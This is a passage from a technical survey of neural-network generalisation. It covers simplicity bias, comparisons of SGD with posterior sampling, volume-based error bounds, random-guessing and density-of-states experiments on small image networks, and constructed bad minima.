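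Two standard components of modern networks also lower complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a fixed spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency, so random weights favour no frequency and produce functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless. So not all neural networks favour simple functions, and popular ones may do so partly because researchers kept the designs that worked.

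### Does SGD follow the posterior?

These results concern untrained networks, so they explain generalisation only if P_SGD(f | S), the share of training runs that end at f, resembles the posterior P(f | S). For linear regression with a random start, the two match exactly. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared them in nonlinear networks.

In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images, which leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that fit the training data. They then compared a million SGD runs, each stopped once it made no training errors, with a million draws from an approximate posterior.

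In both samples, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the total, and they were the same functions. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Of all the functions that fit the training data, only about 1 in 10^25 makes three or fewer mistakes on the test images, so both methods found functions that are extremely rare among those that fit.

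They also found that some test images were much harder than others and that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, which makes the close match less surprising. The probability of a function is then roughly a product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Agreement on all 10^30 functions therefore requires only that SGD and random sampling have the same error rate on each of the 100 images, though that is still a real similarity.

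The posterior was also an approximation. Guess and check would never finish with 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks of infinite width. In that limit, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve whose covariances depend on the architecture. They also treated the two labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and used a squared-error loss, which gave them a formula for the posterior that they could sample from. For the usual classification loss they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation, and the probabilities matched less closely. Pakman and colleagues object that results that assume infinite width do not directly apply to practical networks.

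The two distributions stayed correlated for image networks trained on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and for four other optimisers. But training settings also affected the results in ways the posterior cannot explain, because it does not depend on those settings. With Adam and the classification loss, the average test error on the digits rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the step size at 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. With the squared-error loss, larger batches improved generalisation.

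The gap between training and the posterior was largest when 20% of the training labels were randomised. Average test error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training still found nearly all the functions with a high posterior probability, but most runs ended at functions that the posterior sample did not contain.

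Mingard and colleagues attribute both the agreement and its failure to differences in volume. If one function fills vastly more weight space than another, SGD probably also reaches it from far more starting points. When volumes differ less, as they do with noisy labels, other features of training matter more. This argument is heuristic, but it is consistent with the binary perceptron, where all solutions have equal volume and algorithms find extremely rare ones.

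### From prior probability to error

We can prove that the posterior itself has a low error when the target function has a high prior probability. Let p be the probability that random weights compute the target. Weights that compute the target fit every correctly labelled training set S, so the probability P(S) that random weights fit S is at least p.

Now consider a function that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of fresh examples. The probability that it gets n independent training examples right is at most

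(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

Averaged over training sets, then, draws that are this bad and still fit make up at most a fraction e^(−εn) of the prior. Dividing by P(S) gives their share of the posterior, so the probability that a posterior draw has an error of at least ε is at most e^(−εn)/p. If we accept a failure probability of δ, we get

error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n

This is the classical bound from the first section with 1/p in place of the number of functions. Pakman and colleagues explain the substitution through guess and check, which needs about 1/p draws on average to hit the target and stops when it does, if not before. In effect, it chooses from about 1/p functions, however many the network can express.

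The term with δ is usually small, so the error is at most about ln(1/p)/n. With p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1,000, this is 13.8/1,000, or about 1.4%. Including the δ term for a failure probability of 5% raises it to 1.7%. According to the ranking formula for the seven-input network, about 11,000 functions have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. For the unbiased learner, p = 2^−128, so with n = 64 the bound is 88.7/64, or 139%. Like the classical bound, this is uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

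The bound depends on the logarithm of p, so even a very small p can be useful. Halving p adds ln 2 to the numerator, so keeping the bound at 10% takes only about seven more examples.

Valle Pérez and colleagues computed a closely related bound for larger networks, using P(S) directly instead of p. They estimated P(S) with a Gaussian process and expectation propagation. For each dataset, they used 10,000 training images and merged the ten classes into two groups of five, so guessing gives an error of about 50%.

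| Dataset | Convolutional network: error | Bound | Fully connected network: error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are loose, and the last is no better than guessing, but they are higher for harder datasets. They also rose with the true error when the experimenters randomised some of the labels. A bound of 13.4% corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^−620, so guess and check would need about 10^620 draws. That probability is still far higher than the 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010, that each labelling would have if all were equally likely.

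One weakness is that the bound covers the posterior, so applying it to trained networks requires assuming that SGD samples the fitting weights roughly in proportion to volume. Another is that the bound depends on the spread of the random weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the much smaller spread they measured in trained networks, every bound rose above 50%. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than random weights do.

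### Why a small network fills a large volume

To use the bound without measuring p, we need a reason to expect p to be large. We expect this because a large network can contain a small one in a huge number of ways. If a few units compute the target, most of the other weights don't matter.

Suppose that 1,600 weights connect two layers of 40 units, that each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a smaller network with four units per layer computes the target. The first four units of each layer can hold a copy of the smaller network. Each of these four units in the second layer receives 40 weights, of which four must match the smaller network and 36 must be zero so that the extra units have no influence. This fixes 160 weights, and the other 1,440 are free. The probability of such a draw is 3^−160, or about 10^−76. A function that needed one exact setting of all 1,600 weights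 would have a probability of 3^−1,600, or about 10^−763.

For a network of width W and depth D that contains a small one of width w, the same count fixes about wW weights per layer, or wWD in all. If each weight can take Q values, p is at least about Q^(−wWD), and the bound becomes

error ≤ about wWD × ln Q / n

Buzaglo and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2024. They assumed discrete weights and noiseless labels from a small teacher network, and they drew uniformly from the weight settings that fit the data. The number of examples needed scales with wWD, not with the total number of weights, W²D, so it grows with W rather than W².

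Continuous weights need a different construction, because a continuous weight has zero probability of being exactly zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) instead gives the extra units strongly negative added constants, so that the ReLU outputs zero. These units then have no effect on later layers, so their outgoing weights can take any value. The copied weights can also vary within a small interval, as long as the small network still computes nearly the same function. The resulting set of weights has positive volume.

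Their theorem concerns weights drawn uniformly from those between −M and M for which every training output is within a tolerance τ of its label. It assumes that the labels are noiseless and that some ReLU network of width w and depth d, with weights in the same range, stays within τ/2 of the true function on all possible inputs. The large network must be wider than w and at least as deep as d. Then, with high probability, the chance that a fresh prediction is off by more than τ is at most of order

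wdWD / n

up to logarithms, with a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. The extra factor d appears because a small change in the weights can grow from layer to layer. In the worst case, the permitted change shrinks exponentially with d, and its logarithm enters the bound. Some deep networks are more stable and avoid most of this cost.

The logarithms are large in practice. For example, with w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, ten inputs between −1 and 1, M = 1 and τ = 0.01, the large network has about 10 million weights. Ignoring the constant, the explicit version of the bound is then about 7.2 million/n, so it gives no useful guarantee for training sets with fewer than about 7.2 million examples. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the required number of examples grows, especially when W is far larger than w.

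The bound of Madhow and Wang is also consistent with the failure of guess and check in wide matrix products, even though a product of width one could express the rank-one target. That failure occurs as the width grows with the number of examples fixed, and the bound becomes vacuous in the same limit. Madhow and Wang's model also has ReLU units and a uniform prior, whereas the matrix products have Gaussian weights. A small teacher guarantees good generalisation only when there are enough examples for the network's width.

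### Corrupted labels and exact recovery

Real data contains some wrong labels, which the small network that computes the true function does not fit. To fit them, Madhow and Wang add a second small network to the proof. It produces a narrow spike at each mislabeled training input, just high enough to match the wrong label, and outputs zero at the other training inputs. Together, the two networks fit all the labels and are still small compared with the large one, so the volume argument still works.

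With m corrupted labels, the error relative to the true function is at most of order

W(wD + m)d / n

again up to logarithms. An adversary may choose which labels to change after seeing all the inputs, but can move each by only a limited amount. The theorem also needs a large enough weight range M and enough spare width to store about m/D corrections in each layer. The inputs must be spread out, so that a narrow spike is unlikely to catch an uncorrupted example.

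If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound does not go to zero. It levels off at about Wε if the depth grows suitably with n and the small network is shallow and much narrower than the large one. With 100 units per layer, 1% of wrong labels brings Wε to 1, before constants or logarithms are included. The bound stays near Wε only over a range of sample sizes, because a factor of ln n eventually makes it grow. The theorem shows that random solutions can tolerate a small number of wrong labels, but it covers much less noise than the experiments with partly random labels used.

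A third result gives an exact answer under stricter conditions. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, study networks with smooth units such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. The labels must be noiseless, and the network must be able to compute the true function exactly. They proved that a random draw from the weights that fit has zero generalisation error once the number of examples reaches

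(number of weights) − (dimension of the set of correct weights) + 1

Roughly, each example removes one dimension from the set of weight settings that fit the data, until almost all the remaining settings compute the true function. In linear regression with 1,000 weights, only one setting is correct, so the correct set has dimension zero and the formula gives 1,001 examples. In a large network with a small teacher, the correct settings form a high-dimensional set, so the formula can give far fewer examples than there are weights.

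All these theorems assume that a network in the chosen family can compute or closely approximate the target, and the bounds are strongest when that network is small. They show that such a target helps random solutions, but they don't explain why real problems should have one.

### What counts as simple

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that simple explanations are more likely to be right, relies on a hidden assumption. Their first objection is that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. Changing the encoding can make a short description long, or the reverse.

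Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the string for a function depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Any 128-row table with 64 yes rows, even one made by shuffling the answers at random, gives a string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones if all the no rows are listed first. That string splits into three words, so K = 21, the same as for the function that copies the last input. The natural order of the rows looks less arbitrary to us, but the function itself does not specify an order.

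Counting parameters does not help either. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α but infinite capacity as classifiers, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which a suitable α can produce any labelling.

The second objection concerns the link between simplicity and generalisation. The classical theorems apply to classes of functions, and give the same guarantee for a small class of complicated functions as for a small class of simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. In their view, calling a small norm or a short description "simple" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

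The derivation of the bound ln(1/p)/n makes no assumption about simplicity, so the bound is not the missing theorem. It would hold equally well for a network whose random weights favoured complicated functions, provided the target was one of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about related bounds, which are tight only if the prior happens to suit the problem.

One could drop the word "simple" and speak only of P(f). Pakman and colleagues come close to this when they call simplicity bias a well-defined property of the learning setup, since the architecture and the distribution of weights determine the probability of every function. This answers the objection about language, because P(f) does not depend on how anyone lists the inputs, but it does not explain why the functions people want networks to learn should have a high P(f).

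Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers without endorsing any. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but then the world's simplicity cannot also explain that success without further support. Another answer is that people make data simple when they choose categories, take measurements and assemble datasets. This seems plausible for labelled photographs but less so for ordinary internet text, which nobody arranged for the purpose. A more modest answer is to defend the assumption separately for each kind of problem.

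The experiments support this last option. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on different targets and found that its error rose with the target's complexity. The network did not generalise on random targets. Teney and colleagues found tasks, including modular arithmetic, on which architectures biased toward more complex functions generalise better than standard ones.

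## Image classifiers found by random guessing: testing the volume hypothesis

The digit experiment in the previous section approximated the posterior by treating networks as infinitely wide. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided this approximation by using guess and check, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. This uses no gradients, so SGD's implicit bias cannot explain how well the resulting networks generalise.

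Guessing weights at random is practical only for tiny training sets. If each guess had a 1/2 chance of being right on each image, fitting 16 images of two classes would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues used 2 to 32 training images from two classes at a time of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their network was a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 weights. LeNet is a small image classifier from the 1990s whose first layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Bad solutions exist for this network, since some settings of its weights fit all the training images but misclassify 10,000 test images.

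The guessed networks still reached a test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that networks can generalise without SGD, and proposed the volume hypothesis as the reason.

### Comparing networks at equal loss

Scaling up the weights of a LeNet layer lowers the loss of a network that already fits the training data but changes none of its answers, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer to a fixed length before computing the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss. Guessed and trained networks in the same bin had similar test accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guessed networks have a high normalised loss.

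Guessed and trained networks can match within each loss bin and still differ greatly in average accuracy. Suppose that low-loss networks classify 95% of test images correctly and high-loss networks 80%, whichever method produces them. If 1% of guessed networks and 99% of trained ones have a low loss, guessing averages about 80% and SGD about 95%. The agreement within bins would show that the loss predicts accuracy equally well for both methods. But the volume hypothesis is about the typical random solution, which in this example is much less accurate than the typical trained one.

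For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guessing with searches that use no gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. Chiang and colleagues noted that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis, since a search that improves step by step does not sample solutions by volume. In the binary perceptron, similar searches succeed by finding extremely rare solutions.

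### A starting range that stalls SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a problem with the SGD side. They used each method to fit 2,000 LeNets to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, kept only the networks with no training errors, and compared their average test accuracy without sorting them into bins.

| Method and distribution of the initial weights | Average test accuracy |
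|---|---|
| Guess and check, uniform in [−1, 1] | 82.8% |
| SGD, uniform in [−1, 1] | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard (Kaiming) initialisation | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had also started SGD from weights in [−1, 1] so that both methods used the same distribution. That range is far too wide for SGD. Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, narrows the range as the number of inputs per unit grows. With 150 inputs per unit, its uniform version draws weights between −0.2 and 0.2. Weights from [−1, 1] are five times as large, and the factor compounds with each layer, so a five-layer network of this kind produces outputs 5⁵ = 3,125 times as large.

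When a network's outputs are large, correctly classified images contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Each training image's contribution is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the other class. When m is 1, this factor is 0.27. If the outputs are 3,125 times larger, the factor is about 10^−1357, which a computer rounds to zero. SGD therefore stops almost as soon as it classifies the last training image correctly, and the margin stays narrow. If the initial weights are smaller, SGD keeps widening the margin long after it has eliminated the training errors.

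Guess and check does not have this problem, because rescaling a layer doesn't change these networks' predictions. Peleg and Hein got similar accuracy from guessing with all four distributions they tried. So the original comparison was between normal guessing and SGD that had barely trained the networks.

Two further tests support this diagnosis. In the first, well-initialised networks trained for only one pass through the data had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks, but SGD's networks were still more accurate within the same loss bin. In the second, Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks with weights drawn from the Kaiming range that already fitted all 16 images. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were as good as those from ordinary starts. SGD thus moved from typical solutions to atypical ones.

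The architecture still contributes a great deal. Chance would give 50% accuracy, and the guessed networks reached 82.8%, about 70% of the improvement over chance that properly initialized SGD achieved. However, the guessed networks misclassified 17.2% of the test images, more than four times the trained networks' 3.7%.

### Margins, width and depth

Peleg and Hein then examined how increasing the network's size affects SGD and random guessing. They attribute effects shared by both methods to the architecture, and effects seen only with SGD to SGD's bias.

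Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing improves with width, but their normalisation made networks of different widths hard to compare. It amounts to dividing the score by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, and these norms can grow with width even when the layers amplify nothing. For example, a layer that passes on its inputs unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 5 with 25 units and 10 with 100 units. A wide network can therefore need a larger true margin than a narrow one to reach the same normalised loss, which makes wide networks look better within a fixed loss bin.

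Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the score, meaning the largest change in the score per unit change of the image. If g(x) is the score of image x and L is its steepest slope anywhere, the distance from x to the decision boundary is at least

|g(x)| / L

because the score cannot fall to zero over a shorter distance. The exact value of L is hard to compute, so they used the steepest slope found at any training or test image. This may be too low, so the result is an estimate of the margin and no longer a guaranteed lower bound. With this normalisation, the test accuracy of guessed networks in a fixed bin fell with width instead of rising. Since the choice of normalisation could reverse the conclusion, Peleg and Hein based their main findings on plain average test accuracy.

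Peleg and Hein tested LeNet, a small residual network and a plain fully connected network on pairs of MNIST digits and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as birds and ships. For each setting they collected 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated this with four different sets of training images. As width increased, SGD improved clearly in every case. Guessing stayed about the same, apart from a small gain for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10, and the probability that a random draw fits the data hardly changed. Margins grew strongly with width for networks trained by SGD, but only slightly for guessed networks. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

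Depth had a different effect. Adding layers always made guessed networks worse, and it made networks trained with SGD either worse or about the same. Random weights also fitted the training images less often in deeper networks. Because both methods showed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks do well on large datasets.

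These results differ from the matrix theorems of Alexander and colleagues, in which guessing gets worse with width and better with depth. Those theorems concern low-rank matrices, which are more likely to arise when many random factors are multiplied, but random deep image networks are not necessarily biased toward functions that separate birds from ships.

Peleg and Hein also trained their narrowest networks on 400 images, and the networks did far better on the test set than when trained on only a few. Weights that generalise well therefore exist in the narrow networks too, but SGD doesn't find them when there is little data. The experiment doesn't show whether a different optimiser could find them from so few images without the extra width.

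### Estimating volumes without guessing

A guesser choosing at random among ten classes would need about 10^600 draws to fit 600 images. To study larger training sets, researchers used a method that the physicists Wang and Landau published in 2001 for counting the states of a physical system at each energy. Applied to a network, the method estimates the density of states g(A, Q), which is how much of the weight space has training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

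The simplest case is a network in which each of the N weights is +1 or −1. Then g(A, Q) is a whole number, the count of weight settings with accuracies A and Q, and all the counts add up to 2^N. The method estimates them with a random walk through the weight settings:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set a factor f to e ≈ 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the accuracies A′ and Q′ of the resulting network.
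3. Move to that network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and record a visit to that pair.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with √f, reset the visit counts and continue.
6. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Step 3 makes the walk visit rare kinds of network more often. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible weight settings fit the training data, and each proposal is a setting picked at random. A walk that accepted every proposal would spend 1% of its time on the fitting settings. With the correct counts in step 3, the walk accepts every proposed move from a non-fitting setting to a fitting one, but only 10/990, or about 1%, of those in the other direction. It then spends half its time on each kind.

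The correct counts are unknown at the start, so step 4 corrects the estimates as the walk proceeds. If the walk visits one kind too often, the estimate for that kind rises, and moves to it become less likely. The visits even out when the estimates reach a ratio of 99 to 1. Shrinking f then makes the corrections finer. The walk determines only the ratios between the counts, but these are enough to find the test accuracy at which most of the fitting networks lie.

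This takes far less computation than guessing because the walk reaches rare networks by small changes from less rare ones. It also tracks how rare they are, unlike an ordinary search.

### Typical solutions that beat SGD

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the method to a small network that had to separate two intertwined spirals of points. At very low training loss, the solutions that filled most of the volume had high test accuracy, and their accuracy increased with depth.

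Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to larger networks and four kinds of task. In physics, the entropy of a state is the logarithm of the volume of configurations that produce it. If S(L, a) is the entropy of networks with training loss L and test accuracy a, a random network with loss L has an average test accuracy of

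∫ a e^(S(L, a)) da / ∫ e^(S(L, a)) da

Entropy is the logarithm of volume, so an accuracy whose entropy is 10 units higher fills about 22,000 times as much volume. The average accuracy is therefore usually close to the accuracy with the highest entropy.

For networks with thousands of weights, changing one weight at a time was too slow. Yang and colleagues borrowed molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating moving atoms, and treated each weight as the position of an atom and the loss as its potential energy. All the weights then move together in each step. These are the main tests:

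- **Spirals.** 40 training points, with networks that started at 116 weights. In all eight combinations of network size and training time, typical solutions beat the average of 100 SGD runs by a wide margin.
- **House prices.** 730 houses for training and as many for testing, with 6,661 weights. Typical solutions had a clearly lower test error than SGD.
- **Handwritten digits.** 250 MNIST images of all ten digits, with 362 weights. Typical solutions generally beat SGD, especially at low training loss. A residual network with 43,604 weights gave a similar result on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.
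- **Polymers.** About 450 polymers, written as strings of text, with a measured electronic property to predict. A language model pretrained on such strings supplied the features, and only a final part with 38,501 weights was sampled or trained. Typical solutions were slightly better than SGD or about equal to it.

The advantage of typical solutions shrank in wider networks. On a version of the spiral problem with numerical outputs and 250 training points, Yang and colleagues varied the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 units. The advantage declined steadily and had vanished at 1,000 units, where the network had more than a million weights. They used Adam for this comparison because SGD performed much worse. The other tasks showed the same trend.

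Peleg and Hein reached the opposite overall result from Yang and colleagues, but in both studies gradient training improved relative to random sampling as networks became wider. Yang and colleagues mostly tested narrow networks, where gradient training is weakest.

Yang and colleagues also used a stricter standard, looking at random networks with the same low training loss as the trained ones. Peleg and Hein accepted any draw that made no training errors. When the weights stay within a limited range, a very low loss requires high scores on the training examples, so it tends to exclude solutions that only just fit. In the digit experiment, typical accuracy started to rise when the training loss fell to about 0.37 and levelled off only at about 0.02. Chiang and colleagues had likewise found that networks with a lower normalised loss generalised better. Claims about typical solutions therefore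 depend on how closely a solution has to fit the training data.

A typical network and a trained one can have the same test accuracy and still behave differently. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared such networks on modular arithmetic. The trained ones were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights. After both kinds had memorised new noisy data, the typical networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%.

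### Counting binary networks with more data

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues had used hundreds or thousands of examples. They suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and they tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

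The networks had weights of +1 or −1. The base network had one layer of image filters and two further layers, with 75,958 weights and therefore about 10^22,866 possible weight settings. A deeper version added a second layer of filters. A wider version, with 151,862 weights, doubled the number of units in the middle layer.

To make the count feasible, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. They divided this range into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and occasionally swapped networks between neighbouring walks, a method called replica exchange. Each proposal flipped three to nine weights. With 300 or 600 images, each walk made at least 400 million steps, and a single estimate took 11 to 27 days on four to six graphics processors.

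Among networks with no training errors, the count fell steeply on both sides of the peak, so a random solution would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with those reached by gradient descent and SGD. Because gradient steps can't be applied directly to a weight that must be +1 or −1, they trained with BinaryConnect, which keeps a real number for each weight, uses only its sign in the network, and applies the gradient step to the real number.

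The table gives test accuracy in percent for random solutions, followed by that for gradient descent on the full training set.

| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
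| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap shrank from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Every gap in the table was smaller at 600 images than at 30, and the same holds for SGD with small batches. But between 300 and 600 images, the gap widened for the deeper network on MNIST under both training methods, and for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST under SGD. These increases were small compared with the variation between training runs.

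In all six rows, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points with 600 images, and it did better with 300 images than a random solution did with 600. Switching from a random solution to gradient descent therefore helped more than doubling the data.

Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more training images also depends on the measure. Gaps in percentage points tend to narrow as both methods approach 100% accuracy, but the ratio of their test errors can still rise. It rose for all three networks on MNIST. With the base network, for example, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio fell for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST, so only those results show a shrinking advantage by both measures.

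The test accuracies of random solutions also clustered more tightly each time the training set grew. With few images, the solutions that fit vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent ends at unusually good ones. More images exclude more of the poor solutions, so the rest cluster around a higher accuracy. Yoshida and colleagues' theorem on random solutions becoming exact makes it plausible that the gap between random solutions and gradient descent eventually closes, but the theorem does not cover ReLU networks like these.

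Wider networks gave slightly better random solutions in five of the six comparisons, by between 0.8 and 2.4 points. Peleg and Hein had found that width had almost no effect on guessing. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets.

### Whether the amount of data explains the disagreement

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions beat SGD when fitting 250 MNIST images, while Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent beat typical solutions by 8 to 17 points when fitting 300. The networks differed in size much more than the training sets did, since one had 362 weights and the others had at least 75,958.

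Dividing the number of examples by the number of weights puts most of the results in order.

| Experiment | Examples per 1,000 weights | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, digits | 691 | Typical solutions |
| Yang and colleagues, spirals, smallest network | 345 | Typical solutions |
| Yang and colleagues, house prices | 110 | Typical solutions |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 57 | Typical solutions |
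| Yang and colleagues, polymers | 12 | Typical solutions slightly, or equal |
| Pakman and colleagues, base network, 600 images | 8 | Gradient descent |
| Pakman and colleagues, base network, 30 images | 0.4 | Gradient descent |
| Yang and colleagues, spirals with numerical outputs, width 1,000 | Under 0.25 | Equal |

On this reading, gradient training has the advantage when the data leave most of the weights undetermined, and loses it when there are many examples per weight. This would explain the effect of width in both Yang and colleagues' study and Peleg and Hein's, and the effect of data that Pakman and colleagues found. The last row fits less well, because gradient training had no lead there even though that row has the fewest examples per weight.

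The evidence for this pattern is weak, though, because the experiments also differ in other ways, including the task, the optimiser, whether the weights were binary and how closely a solution had to fit the data. Nobody has varied the number of weights and the number of examples separately while holding these fixed.

The biggest network in any of these studies has about a million weights, far fewer than large modern networks have. The count by Pakman and colleagues covers only networks with binary weights, and they present their work as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of large-scale training.

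### Volume or simplicity

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses the name "volume hypothesis" for the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of neighbourhoods in weight space largely determine which networks gradient descent produces. The experiments above test a different claim, also called the volume hypothesis, that among weight settings that give no training errors, those that generalise well fill a large volume.

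Pakman and colleagues doubt that this second claim explains anything by itself. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation, because the training set alone does not determine which solutions generalise well. For instance, if the correct labels of all the test images were reversed, the LeNets that Peleg and Hein found by random guessing would score 17.2% instead of 82.8%, but every volume would stay the same.

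Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which makes solutions that generalise fill a large volume when the correct function is simple. They interpret the sharper peaks in their counts the same way, as probability concentrating on fewer functions when there are more data to fit.

The measurements are just as useful despite this objection. The accuracy of a random solution on a given dataset is well defined, and comparing it with a trained network's accuracy shows how much gradient training adds. Simplicity bias in random weights can explain why a random binary network gets 75.0% of MNIST test images right after fitting 600 of them, but the further 13.5 points that gradient descent gains on the same network need a separate explanation.

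## Solutions that fit the data and fail on purpose

Random guessing shows what a typical solution is like, but it would hardly ever produce a network that gets every training example right and most test examples wrong. Researchers have to build such a network deliberately to find out how bad a solution can be and how far it lies from the good ones.

### Rewarding wrong answers

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, changed the training loss so that it also rewarded mistakes. They took extra examples from the same source as the training set, called them the poison set, and minimised

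(1 − β) × average of −log p over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term falls as the network gets training examples right, and the second falls as it gets poison examples wrong. With two classes, this amounts to adding examples with the wrong label. A network with enough weights can bring both terms close to zero.

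In their first test, two classes of points lay along a spiral. They ran ordinary SGD and, after every tenth pass through the data, started a side run from the current weights with the poisoned loss. The side runs ended at nearby weights, with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run also fitted the training set but scored 98.5% on the test set. On photographs of house numbers, which have ten classes, an ordinary ResNet-18 (a standard image network) and a poisoned one both reached 100% training accuracy, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on the test set and the poisoned one 28.2%.

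Networks can therefore express functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* draws this point from the experiment. But the poisoned loss uses labels that ordinary training doesn't use, and nothing in the ordinary loss pushes the weights towards such functions. The experiment doesn't show whether SGD could reach a bad solution by minimising the ordinary loss alone.

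### Starting from random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* that changing only the starting point of training can lead stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to a solution that fits the training data but does poorly on new data. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these copies, then used its weights as the starting point for normal training on the original images with their true labels.

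The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network fitted practically all the training images in every case.

| Training on the true labels | Ordinary random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With random crops and flips | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

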